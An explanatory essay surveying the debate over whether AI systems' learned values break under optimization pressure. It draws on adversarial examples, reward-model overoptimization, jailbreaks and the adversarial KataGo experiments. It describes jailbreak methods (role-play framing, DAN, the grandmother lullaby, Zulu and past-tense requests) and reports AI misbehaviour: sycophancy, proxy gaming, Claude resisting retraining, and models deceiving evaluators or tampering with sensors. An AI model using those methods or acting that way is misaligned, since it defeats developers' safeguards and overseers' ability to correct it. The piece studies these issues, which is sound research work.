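# Will learned AI values break under optimization pressure? The evidence from adversarial examples, jailbreaks and reward models

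## Why adversarial examples suggest that learned values will break

Neural networks learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. To build software that recognizes birds, engineers show a network many labelled photographs, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. AI companies now shape how chatbots behave in much the same way. They reward examples of good behaviour, penalize examples of bad behaviour, and hope that the training carries over to situations the examples didn't cover. In a system that acts on its own, whatever it learns this way functions as its values, but only in the sense that it determines which outcomes the system brings about.

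Since 2013 researchers have known that neural networks with excellent results on ordinary inputs can fail badly on adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make a model err and often look ordinary to people. A model's adversarial robustness is how well it behaves on such inputs. Because of this weakness, some of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk expect the values an AI learns in training to fail in the same way under strong optimization pressure, meaning a search that selects hard for options scoring highly on some measure. Their critics reply that robustness improves as models grow, or that an agent has no reason to search for ways to fool itself.

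### An altered photograph, a flattering answer and a jailbreak

Training an image classifier starts from a loss, a number $L$ that measures how wrong the network's answer is. The algorithm works out how $L$ would change with each of the network's internal numbers, the parameters $\theta$, and moves them a little in the direction that lowers it. An attacker can run the same calculation on the picture. The attacker leaves the parameters alone, works out how $L$ changes with each pixel of the image $x$, and moves every pixel by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

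$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues applied this formula to a photograph of a panda in 2014. People could see no difference in the altered picture, but the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. The property that makes networks trainable also makes them easy to attack, as *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay on adversarial examples and AI alignment, discusses at length.

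A reward model is a network that predicts human judgements. People compare pairs of chatbot answers, the network learns which answers they tend to prefer, and developers then train the chatbot on the network's scores, because they can't pay people to grade every practice answer. The score is a proxy, a measure that stands in for what the developers want. Suppose the people comparing answers slightly preferred those that praised their questions. The reward model will score such answers a little higher, and thousands of training steps will push the chatbot towards praise whether or not its answers improve. *The Problem* (2025) lists flattery among the predictable results of training on human ratings. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless governments halt its development. Past some point,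 training for a higher score can make the chatbot worse. Researchers call this overoptimization and have measured it in experiments.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A chatbot that refuses a direct request for a nerve-gas recipe may supply one when the user makes the request part of a story in which the chatbot plays a character. According to MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a few words are enough to jailbreak every AI to date, and users often find those words within hours of a model's release.

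### Who or what does the searching

In each of these cases, a search finds a flaw in something a network has learned, but the source of the search differs. An outside attacker alters the panda's pixels or writes the jailbreak. Attackers want the model to fail, can try as often as their access allows, and need only one success. With the flattering chatbot, the pressure comes from training, which changes the chatbot step by step so that its answers score higher with the reward model. The reward model fails even though nobody intends it to. A future AI could also supply the pressure itself. If it generates many plans and compares them by its own learned values, it may find a plan that scores far too high on those values and carry it out.

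These pressures can combine. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR AI, describes how most proposals for aligning AI pair a main system, which acts in the world, with helper systems that train it or check its work. If the helpers have exploitable flaws, the main system can satisfy the helpers without doing what people want. This might happen without any planning, because training rewards whatever the helpers accept, or because the main system plans it.

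Evidence about attackers does not necessarily apply to training or planning. When a user talks a chatbot into giving a nerve-gas recipe, the user searched for the prompt that worked, so we learn little about which plans the chatbot would pursue on its own. A chatbot that withstood every user might still have been trained with a reward model that would fail under ten times more training. Developers can stop a training run early or collect new human judgements on the answers it now produces, but they can't step in this way when an AI weighs plans privately. It is also much less clear that an AI would look for the errors in its own values at all.

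### The pessimists' argument in premises

Stated with some care, the argument runs:

1. Training makes a system's values match the intended ones only on inputs like those in its training.
2. A strong optimizer leaves those familiar inputs behind, and among the unfamiliar ones it selects for errors in its favour.
3. Further training does not remove the errors faster than the optimizer finds them.
4. Nothing else, such as human oversight or a cap on the search, stops the optimizer in time.

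If all four hold, learned values break under enough pressure.

Adversarial examples bear most directly on the claim that training fits only familiar inputs. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* discusses two experiments that suggest different explanations. In one, Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on ten million new ones. Yet most axes of the boundary it had learned were wrong, so it would assign some points on one sphere to the other. A person would have needed far fewer examples to notice that every point lay at one of two distances from the centre.

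Andrew Ilyas and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to real patterns in the data that networks use and people do not notice, rather than to a sloppy fit. They trained a network only on images altered to fool a classifier, each labelled with the classifier's wrong answer. A bird altered until the classifier took it for a bicycle, for example, was labelled "bicycle". The new network still did well on ordinary, unaltered photographs, so the invisible alterations must have carried real information about what bicycles look like. For values, this is arguably more worrying than a sloppy fit, which improves with more data. If a network has learned some pattern other than the intended one, and that pattern predicts human approval just as well on all the available examples, more examples of the same kind will reveal no error to correct.

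Rare errors in learned values matter more when a search selects from more plans. Let the score that learned values give a plan be $S = V + E$, where $V$ is the plan's true worth and $E$ is the error. Suppose that one plan in a million has an error large enough to lift it above every sound plan. Someone who considers a hundred typical plans will almost certainly never meet one. A search through a billion plans will meet about a thousand, and because it keeps the plan with the highest score, it will choose one of them, even though the values are still right for 99.9999 per cent of plans.

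The strength of this argument depends on whether an AI would search for plans that exploit flaws in its own values. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, denies that a capable agent would do this. Since at least 2018, a prominent critic has also disputed the claim that further training cannot keep up.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2018

That year Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote a long comment on the research programme of Paul Christiano, who was then at OpenAI. Christiano hoped to train an AI that accepts human correction, then use it to help train and check stronger successors. Yudkowsky thought the plan would fail at the first step. He expected gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, to produce something that mostly conforms to the human examples but has "weird squiggles" in it. He meant inputs, like those that adversarial examples expose, that are absent from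 the training data and look typical of it but still break the intended labelling. "You cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power," he wrote, at least not with any amount a real project could obtain. He added that powerful systems would expose such flaws on their own, since any output that achieves a difficult goal is already strange compared with a random one. He would happily have recommended giving Goodfellow a billion dollars to work on the problem, but did not expect him to solve it before someone tried to build general AI.

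Christiano guessed the opposite, that adversarial training (finding the inputs on which a model fails and training it on them) would probably give robustness with a large enough network and enough data. He thought that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network, and so more data, than classifying most images correctly. He also rejected the picture of a system that learns on normal inputs and then encounters strange ones without having trained on any, because he expected developers to keep training the system on the strange inputs that its own search produced.

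He granted that a handful of errors could be fatal, for instance if the system's only mistake was to dismantle the mechanism meant to correct it. But he answered that a model need not reproduce human judgement exactly if it leaves a very wide margin around anything irreversible. Another participant doubted that anyone could keep such a margin around catastrophe in an AI with a job as large as preventing nuclear war, because the danger would be present throughout its reasoning.

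Christiano's and Yudkowsky's estimates were closer than their tone suggested. Christiano saw more than a one-in-three chance that solutions to alignment would keep working as AI grows, much as a well-written cryptography library keeps working with longer keys. He thought Yudkowsky was more than 90 per cent sure that they would not. Christiano's estimate leaves plenty of room for the possibility that each new generation of AI will need new fixes, which he said he took seriously.

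### MIRI's case now

MIRI has since shifted the argument's emphasis from odd inputs to odd goals. In *The Problem*, MIRI predicts that training will lead AIs to pursue "unpredictable proxies" of what developers trained for, and that these will be "brittle in the face of increasing intelligence." It draws an analogy to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes. A taste for sugar and fat served that end while food was scarce, but people then invented junk food. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference in the training environment had turned into a big one after a technological upgrade.

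In this scenario, the optimization pressure comes from the agent itself rather than from an adversary. As the agent becomes better able to change its surroundings, it gains options that its training never covered. MIRI adds that developers normally get AI to work by trial and error, which they could not do with a system able to seize control after one failure.

Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case to a wide audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An online supplement, *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, discusses an experiment in which versions of Anthropic's Claude resisted what they took to be an attempt to train away their harmlessness. Yudkowsky and Soares call this weak evidence of real harmlessness, because an AI that cared about some brittle proxy of harmlessness would also resist. They argue that a smarter Claude might invent a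 way to satisfy the proxy without being harmless, much as people invented birth control and could have sex without reproducing.

MIRI guesses that a jailbreak changes the character a model is playing but not its underlying drives, and doubts that it makes much sense to speak of current models' preferences. So even on MIRI's view, a successful jailbreak is evidence that training has failed to produce simple, consistent motives, rather than a small-scale demonstration of values breaking.

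The argument therefore depends heavily on evolution, a single and awkward case, because nothing in natural selection checked what people wanted or adjusted the method. Christiano has suggested animal breeding as a better comparison. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and deference would quite likely be friendly and deferential across the range of behaviour that humans now show. Breeding might still fail, but plausibly only far beyond present human abilities.

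### Faces

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued against the idea that small errors in learned values must be disastrous. She was responding to Yudkowsky's 2009 argument that "value is fragile". He argued that if one component of human values is missing, the best possible future by the remaining standards may be worthless to people. For example, an AI that valued good experiences but had no notion of boredom might repeat one perfect moment for ever.

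Grace replied that one could call human faces fragile on the same grounds, since a face without a nose does not look like a face. Yet machine learning does not make mistakes like leaving out the nose. She pointed to a website of computer-generated faces, almost none of which are visibly malformed. A person who writes down human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose. A network that learns from a great deal of data makes smaller errors, spread more evenly. Grace thought that an AI that learned her values as well as AI has learned faces might well carry them out better than she does.

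She did not claim that the match would be perfect. People's values differ from one another's, so some mismatch must be tolerable, and more training data should reduce it. She made an exception for an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to share the intended values, because its real goals could be almost anything.

Soares's rebuttal was "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human." When someone asked what he meant, he granted that AIs can figure out what a face is, but said that if you ask one for the most facelike image possible, the result will not look much like a human face.

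The reply depends on the difference between sampling and maximizing. The program behind the portraits is a sampler. It converts random numbers into an image, and it was trained to produce images that resemble real photographs, not to search for the most facelike image possible. A maximizer would use a different network, one that scores how facelike an image is, and adjust the pixels until the score stopped rising. When engineers tried this with image classifiers, they got static or dreamlike tangles of eyes and textures, which the classifiers labelled with near-total confidence. In the terms used above, a sampler mostly returns images with an ordinary error $E$, while a maximizer finds the images where $E$ is largest. Similarly, a system can write a typical essay if it knows what essays look like, but to find the best possible essay it needs a measure of quality that stays accurate on the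 strangest candidates the search turns up. An AI that plans by maximizing uses its values as this measure, so they need to be accurate on strange candidates too.

Defenders of the analogy fairly replied that nobody generates faces by simply maximizing a score. Setting the portrait generator's random numbers to zero yields its most typical face, which looks like a normal person. Image generators that follow a written prompt often do use a score, but they balance it against realism, and an AI might plan in the same way. However, this balance means accepting a lower score. The loss is small for faces, which are common in the training data, but it could be large for plans, because people want advanced AI partly to do things nobody has done before.

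Grace's analogy is a good answer to the old fear that training would drop a whole component of human values. It gives much less reason to be reassured about a planner that maximizes. It also doesn't settle a further dispute with Soares and others on his side, who say they always expected an advanced AI to understand human values and doubt only that it would act on them.

### Proxy gaming

One can take the problem of maximizing a flawed score seriously without accepting MIRI's forecast. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has for years treated it as a research problem within ordinary machine learning. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which he wrote with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, lists robustness, monitoring and alignment among the main areas of safety work, and connects robustness to alignment. Developers cannot write human goals down in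 full, so they train models to represent those goals. A capable system trained to score well on such a model will exploit its flaws much as an attacker would, so the model must be adversarially robust even when there is no attacker.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, calls the resulting failure proxy gaming and discusses it first among the ways people could lose control of AI. A familiar example is a recommendation system trained to hold users' attention, as a proxy for serving them well, that ends up promoting whatever keeps them scrolling. Because AI systems increasingly supervise the training of other AI systems, Hendrycks and his colleagues want researchers to harden the supervising models against exploitation. Since they do not assume that hardening will be enough, they also ask for ways to detect when a system has begun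 to game its proxy, so that people can step in before the damage grows.

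## Why some think learned values can hold without being fully robust

Several researchers more optimistic than Hendrycks doubt that an AI's own values need to be hardened against exploitation. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that jailbreaks are poor evidence that AI is hard to control. Alex Turner argues that an agent with a value has no reason to look for inputs where that value fails, so such inputs can exist without doing much harm.

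### What a jailbreak is evidence of

In their late 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, machine-learning researchers Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent, largely because developers have more power over a neural network than anyone has over a person. Developers can read every number in the network and change any of them with gradient descent. Parents can only reward, punish and set an example, yet most children grow up to share their culture's values fairly well. Pope and Belrose also expected training to break up any secret plan to kill people, because the circuitry behind the plan could be improving the model's performance instead. Steven Byrnes, a more pessimistic alignment researcher, quotes these arguments in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

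Byrnes objected that they apply only to AI trained much as chatbots are now. A person can have a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it, and an AI that kept learning as it worked might do the same. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Belrose flatly denied that the case depends on chatbot-like AI. She thought it holds whenever developers adjust a network's internals directly. She added that developers can also cut an AI's reasoning short, make it explain itself in human language or restore an earlier version.

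Pope and Belrose answered the objection that developers keep failing to prevent jailbreaks, despite trying hard, by arguing that jailbreaks "are themselves an AI control method." On their account, the developer trains the model to refuse, the user writes a prompt to make it comply, and the model follows whoever acted last. Pope had compared this earlier in the year to a game of ping-pong, where the ball's changes of direction don't show that it has an inner tendency to reverse. He also wrote that AIs become "more controllable and more robust as they scale", citing OpenAI's successive assistants up to GPT-4. Experiments can test that claim regardless of how one interprets jailbreaks.

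Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, said in the same comment thread that he didn't really understand the point about control. The developer wanted a model that would never say racist things, whatever anyone typed, but a little adversarial pressure made it say them. In his view, the developer had therefore failed at alignment, even if the attacker may have succeeded. Marks suspected that part of the cause was drives left over from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text from the web. He considered removing those drives part of alignment. Another commenter defended Pope and Belrose by arguing that a human has to carry out the jailbreak, not the AI itself.

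Marks has the stronger argument here. A car that starts without a key is easy to drive, but its owner doesn't control it. Likewise, if anyone can redirect a model, the values its developer tried to instil have not survived pressure. The defence that the AI doesn't jailbreak itself is more promising, and Pope had already developed it in March 2023.

In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope granted that ChatGPT "quickly fails against a clever prompter." But he said it doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards the strange prompts that would let it break its own rules. He argued that enough pain, hunger or exhaustion would make anyone behave badly, however moral they are, yet nobody concludes from this that everyone has bad values. He thought the important question is whether a system seeks or avoids the inputs that break its values. People take steps to avoid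 being tortured into wrongdoing, and he argued that an AI would also protect itself if it knew it was vulnerable and didn't want attacks on it to succeed. He expected that making an AI want to resist attacks would be far easier than making it immune to all of them.

Pope thought ChatGPT and GPT-4 arguably had weak versions of it already, since they appeared to object to being jailbroken when he raised the subject. That is thin evidence, because a chatbot trained to sound responsible would give the same answers whether or not anything in it steered away from bad inputs. Pope also acknowledged that neither model could yet do anything to make itself harder to attack.

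*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, agrees with Marks and goes further. Inner misalignment means that a model behaved as intended in training but learned some other objective, which shows when conditions change. The post considers only flagrant requests, such as one for a nerve-agent recipe. Nobody who rated answers for training marked such a recipe as good, so the training signal was correct. A model that has read most of the internet can tell that the request is harmful, and companies have strong commercial reasons to stop models from complying. If training can instil any value easily, it should be able to instil "don't help people cause obvious serious harm." Yet users have got past refusals by translating the request into Zulu, putting it in the past tense or hiding it in a data file. The post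 concludes that models learned to refuse based on narrow cues, which stop working on unfamiliar prompts.

Some readers objected that a language model can play many characters, so a jailbreak can bring out a different character without changing the well-behaved assistant's values. One well-known jailbreak, for example, tells the model that it is DAN, a character who can "Do Anything Now". The post's author replied that the whole system's safety is what matters, and that if alignment were easy, developers should be able to make the good character so dominant that realistic attacks never bring out another.

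Other readers said that being fooled differs from having bad values. In one old jailbreak, the user says that their late grandmother used to sing the recipe for napalm as a lullaby. A model that believes the story and complies is gullible, but its reasoning about what would comfort a grieving grandson may be sound. One commenter took this as a sign that models have absorbed human morality, because otherwise an appeal to moral reasons wouldn't affect them. That is a fair reading of the grandmother story, but it doesn't fit jailbreaks that consist of apparent gibberish, which can't have persuaded the model of anything, or of a plain request in Zulu. Those cases are evidence that refusal training generalizes badly, but they don't show whether an AI left to itself would look for such inputs, which is the subject of Turner's argument.

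### Turner's two children

Turner (2022), in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, defines a value as an influence on an agent's decisions across a range of situations. On his account, someone who values candy has thousands of small learned tendencies, such as reaching for candy when it comes into view, making candy a goal when they are hungry and a half-formed plan could lead to it, and salivating when someone says "candy". A person who lost the last of these tendencies would still value candy. Likewise, two students can both care about school even if one cares more about grades and the other more about learning, and both will probably do well.

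Turner agrees that such values have adversarial examples. Anyone who searched for the thought that most strongly excites a person's candy tendencies would probably find something bizarre that wouldn't produce much candy if carried out. But he denies that the person would run this search.

To explain why, he imagines a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. Suppose she could make him care, above all, about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. She is now the grader of his plans, and he will look for the one she would score highest. But her judgement has flaws, and an attractive gym teacher, for example, might make her rate some plans too generously. A dim child may never find these flaws, and the highest-scoring plan he can think of may well be to study. A brilliant child will find them, so she would need to judge correctly every plan he could imagine. This selection of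 overrated plans is called the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse as the search widens.

Now suppose she makes him care about working hard. Schemes to impress his mother without working, or to convince himself that he has worked, don't appeal to him because they involve no work. He may misjudge what hard work requires, but the mistake gains him nothing he values, and he would like to correct it.

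Turner applies the same reasoning to an AI that values diamonds. The AI chooses plans by how many diamonds it expects them to yield, and it chooses what to think about in the same way. It could imagine, in detail, a hostile superintelligence that argues for its own construction. But it can predict that doing so could corrupt its judgement and lead to fewer diamonds, so it works on its manufacturing process instead. It may still overrate a plan by accident, but nothing drives it to seek out the plan it would overrate most. Turner concludes that developers should stop trying to build a grader with no exploitable flaws and instead build an agent that doesn't need one.

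If he is right, the pessimists' second premise is false, because a strong optimizer wouldn't select for errors in its own favour. His argument also bears on the dispute over Grace's faces, since he thinks a sensible agent plans very differently from a maximizer that produces static when it optimizes for a face detector's score.

Vivek Hebbar, whom Turner quotes, suggested how an agent could avoid flaws in its judgement that it hasn't found. Suppose the agent is asked to rate the plan "search as widely as possible and do whatever I rate highest." If it knows its ratings are imperfect, it can predict that such a search would find a bad plan that it mistakenly rates highly, so it gives the search a low rating. It can do this without knowing where the flaws are. This is a good answer, though the agent also gives up the excellent plans that only a wide search would have found.

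Turner's sketch of a planning program shows how much depends on limiting the search. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing. A generator proposes five changes, the agent keeps the first that it expects to yield more diamonds, and the cycle repeats until no change helps. If the agent fatally overrates one plan in a million, as in the earlier example, then a run of 200 cycles exposes it to at most 1,000 plans and a roughly one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting a bad one. But this assumes that the generator keeps proposing ordinary plans. The agent keeps only changes that score higher on its diamond value, so over a long enough run it could move towards plans that this value overrates. Turner says that the sketch leaves a lot out, and the missing part would have to include a way for the agent to notice that it is drifting.

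Turner has an imaginary Nate Soares raise a related objection, that getting smarter amounts to considering more options, which brings the curse back. Turner answers that an AI that cares about diamonds wouldn't want to become smarter in a way that deluded it, for the same reason that its designers wouldn't want it to. He accepts that the AI then has its own alignment problem with its successors, and expects it to cope.

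### Values that were slightly wrong from the start

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, raised a different objection in the comments on a companion essay. He agreed that successfully instilling good values would remove the danger, but asked why training should produce the child who values hard work rather than an "almost-value-child", who values doing challenging things that require hard work. The almost-value-child enrols in harder and harder courses, and his grades get worse and worse. He never fools himself or his mother, but what he values is only close to what she wanted, and he ends up further from her hopes as he gets better at pursuing it.

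Shah said the worry is that developers will reward the wrong thing without noticing, not that one candy tendency will be deleted. They might reward a diamond-making AI for a plan that produced pictures of diamonds, because they mistook the pictures for real diamonds. Or they might reinforce the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", which did lead to diamonds in training, and later find that the AI has covered everything in clear quartz. In the notation used earlier, Turner has shown that the agent won't look for errors $E$ that it would recognize as errors. But if $E$ is the gap between the agent's values and its designers', the agent won't see it as an error to avoid.

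Turner replies to a version of this in a footnote. He argues that if his child likes mocha and he likes latte, the child is obviously not searching for the plans on which they most disagree, and that most differences in taste are harmless. But he accepts that an AI that wanted only paperclips would systematically choose plans that are terrible for people. He and Shah both think that some differences in values are harmless and some are fatal, but they disagree about which kind training is likely to leave.

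Shah also doubted that Turner's distinction was as clear as it looked. If the diamond AI ran a vast fleet of factories, it might find a way to save energy that added impurities to the stones. At that scale, even a 0.001 per cent saving would be enormous. The AI would have to work out whether the stones still counted as diamonds, while its own drive for efficiency kept producing borderline cases. Shah thought one could fairly describe the AI as searching, through its plans, for errors in its own values. Turner answered that an agent of his kind may come across such errors but wants to avoid them, whereas the mother's first child looks for them.

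A reader of Turner's essay also worried about what happens to values as an agent matures. Suppose the hard-working boy moves to a tropical island to study remotely, with a grandmother who bakes cakes and never scolds. The habits that kept him working at school no longer apply, so he has to notice what they were for, make "working hard" a conscious goal and plan for it. The reader argued that an explicit goal like this can be maximized, and that a superintelligent AI would combine all its values into a single objective that may look nothing like them. A human version would be a kind person who reasons their way to an extreme ideology. Another reader answered that whether the boy adopts the goal, and how he uses it, depends on the values he already has. Few children who start out with "don't kill" and "be a good friend" abandon those values when they become reflective adults, largely because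 holding the values makes them unwilling to give them up. That seems true of people, but no person has had the power to rewrite their own mind that the first reader imagines an AI having.

### The grader in training

Even if a finished agent needs no grader, something has to give it its values. Turner proposes taking a pretrained model and rewarding it when it collects diamonds, so a person or a program must decide when it has collected one.

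Marks raised the same difficulty for Pope and Belrose. He worried that training for answers that look good to human evaluators would teach an AI to slip in subtle errors that raise its score, or to tamper with the sensors the evaluators rely on. Suppose the AI knows that a person presses a thumbs-up button when satisfied, and that in training the person was happy whenever the button was pressed. Marks saw no clear reason for the AI to value the person's happiness rather than the button press. Developers could stop training before the AI learned to deceive them, but he wanted a stronger argument that its values would be good enough by then.

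Pope's partial answer was that humans came to love ice cream because eating it set off reward circuits in the brain, so the lesson for AI is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions." He added that this isn't easy, since developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape they don't know. One reader asked whether he was simply proposing to use the true reward function. Pope also argued that training, unlike computer security, usually involves no clever adversary. Attackers adapt to a defence that blocks 99 per cent of them, but gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat a method that instils good values 99 per cent of the time. He is right that gradient descent has no hostile intent, but the chatbot became flattering without an adversary too.

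Shah and Charles Foster, who took Turner's side, made the most progress on this question. Foster argued that more has to go right with an agent that maximizes a grader's score, because developers must make it care about that score and also build a grader it can't exploit. With an agent that values diamonds, they need only make it care about diamonds. Shah replied that both difficulties come from the deeper problem of accurately judging what the model does in training. Developers will reinforce the wrong values if they can't do that, and if they can, they already have a good grader. Foster hoped to avoid judging plans altogether by reading the model's internal reasons for them, but Shah considered that another way of judging accurately. Foster eventually agreed that it isn't obvious which design is more promising, though he still preferred his own.

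Shah conceded that instilling a value might need only an 80 per cent solution to the judging problem, while a grader under attack from its own agent might need more than 99 per cent. The figures were only an illustration, but the concession deserves more weight than he gave it, because there is good reason to expect such a difference. A grader used in training has to be right only about what a partly trained model actually tries, and people can check and correct it during training, whereas a grader that a superintelligent planner is trying to satisfy has to be right about everything the planner can imagine. Turner's argument therefore makes the task easier but still requires a grader. How much easier depends on how far a model with slightly wrong values can depart from what people intended.

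### Do people have adversarial examples?

Turner often uses people as an example. He says they have imperfect values and think about their own thinking, and in ordinary life they don't need to worry about plans that would hijack their judgement. Knowing whether adversarial examples exist for people at all would help us assess this argument.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo trained image classifiers to withstand small changes to a picture, then searched for larger changes that would still fool them. They measured the size of a change by squaring the difference in each of the picture's colour values, adding up the squares and taking the square root. They allowed changes of up to 30 on this scale, while two typical photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, differ by about 130. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528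 colour values, so a change of 30, spread evenly, would shift each value by about 8 per cent of its full range.

The researchers showed people the altered pictures for up to 0.8 seconds. The alterations that changed the classifiers' answers also changed what people reported seeing, so that a picture of one animal could pass for another. Random alterations of the same size had no effect on people's judgements, so the direction of the change mattered, not just its size. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes this as a hopeful sign for machines, because if the same alterations fool both, the hardened classifiers must divide up images much as people do. The result is less comforting for people, because it means that someone without access to a brain's wiring can search for its weak points on a model that resembles it.

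A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* worried that human values could be attacked in the same way, which would undermine any plan to train an AI by asking people how good various unfamiliar situations are. Pope has described how such an attack might work. The attacker would build an AI model of how a particular person learns, search for a series of experiences that changes the model's values, and then arrange those experiences for the person. He doubted that any language model existing in 2023 could support a strong attack of this kind, but thought this was due to a lack of trying rather than a lack of capability.

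The picture experiment gives only limited support to this worry. Participants had to name an animal after seeing it for less than a second, with no time to reconsider, whereas people usually have more time when they act on their values, and often have friends to talk to. In an earlier online discussion, one alignment researcher suggested that explicit reasoning should let people detect when something is exploiting their snap judgements. Another replied that reasoning has its own adversarial examples, which are extremely persuasive but wrong arguments, and cited cults and Nazism as cases where people had found some. History supports the second researcher's claim that such arguments exist, but we can't infer from either history or the experiment how many people would succumb to a search far more powerful than any propagandist's.

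None of this refutes Turner's argument, which is about what agents seek out when left to themselves. In one of his examples, a kind man becomes abusive whenever he stays with his wife in a particular holiday home. The man knows this, so he avoids the place and tries to get rid of the anger. That protects his wife as long as he knows about the problem before he arrives and nobody else decides where they go.

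## Does robustness improve as AI systems become more capable?

If Pope is right that AIs become more robust as they scale, the most capable systems should be the hardest to fool. The board game Go is a favourable test of this claim because Go programs overtook the best human players about a decade ago, their opponents can only place stones or pass, and they train against an opponent that is trying to win.

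### Superhuman Go programs and a very bad opponent

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses both to look ahead. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and in theory an idealized version of this training produces a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

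Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. The adversary played many games against frozen copies of KataGo, which couldn't learn from their losses, and it learned only from its own turns. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

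The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game while behind on points. Belrose added a rule against passing too early, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. The team then trained another adversary against the patched program, using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, where KataGo is far stronger than any human player. At ten million visits, which take over an hour a move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

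Human amateurs beat this adversary easily, because it plays Go badly. It beats KataGo by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the strategy against several other leading Go programs.

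KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2025) tested this defence and two others against freshly trained adversaries. The second defence was nine rounds of training an adversary and then retraining KataGo to beat it. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which takes in the whole board at once, in case the old design had trouble detecting large rings.

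| Defence | Defender's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91 per cent adversary used a new trick unrelated to rings, and training it took 6 per cent as much computing power as training the system it beat. Against the nine-round defence, the adversary that won 42 per cent of games took 26 per cent as much. The one that won 81 per cent took less than 5 per cent, but its win rate fell to 4 per cent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move. Every attack in the table except the first used a variant of the ring. A novice can learn to defend against all the ring attacks from a short explanation,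 but KataGo didn't learn the general idea from nine rounds of examples.

The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a less technical account by Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024), reports that one ring attack on the December 2023 version of KataGo won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits but 27 per cent at 65,536. Training KataGo to beat any one known adversary also took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against enough attacks might make a Go program fully robust, if researchers can find varied attacks with less computing power or get the network to learn more from each one.

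Superhuman average play clearly did not make KataGo robust, even in a narrow game. The pessimists' premise that training can't remove errors as fast as an optimizer finds them has also held up in Go so far. But a Go policy is not a set of values, and KataGo still played to win when it misjudged who was winning. The search for its mistakes also came from outside. KataGo's own search uses a learned estimate to pick moves, so it should tend to find moves that the estimate overrates, yet more search made KataGo harder to beat. That is mildly encouraging for Turner's side, though a Go program can work out exactly where each move leads from the rules, and an AI planning in the real world could not.

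### Larger models and longer reasoning

Language models allow a more direct test of scale, because developers release the same model in several sizes. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested models with between 8 million and 14 billion parameters. Most tasks involved classifying text, such as telling spam from ordinary email, because wrong labels are easier to count than harmful answers. Among models that had not been trained against attacks, larger ones were often, but not consistently, harder to fool. On film reviews, an attack that almost always fooled the smallest model in one family fooled the largest less than a fifth of the time, but on spam, making a model fifty times larger made it easier to fool.

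Adversarial training improved robustness far more than increasing model size did. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent, and larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness. But at every size tested, when attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker gained. This advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues think that defence could eventually take less computing power than attack. That would partly vindicate Christiano's 2018 guess about adversarial training, but for now it is an extrapolation. Models of every size were also not very robust to an attack that differed a lot from those in their training.

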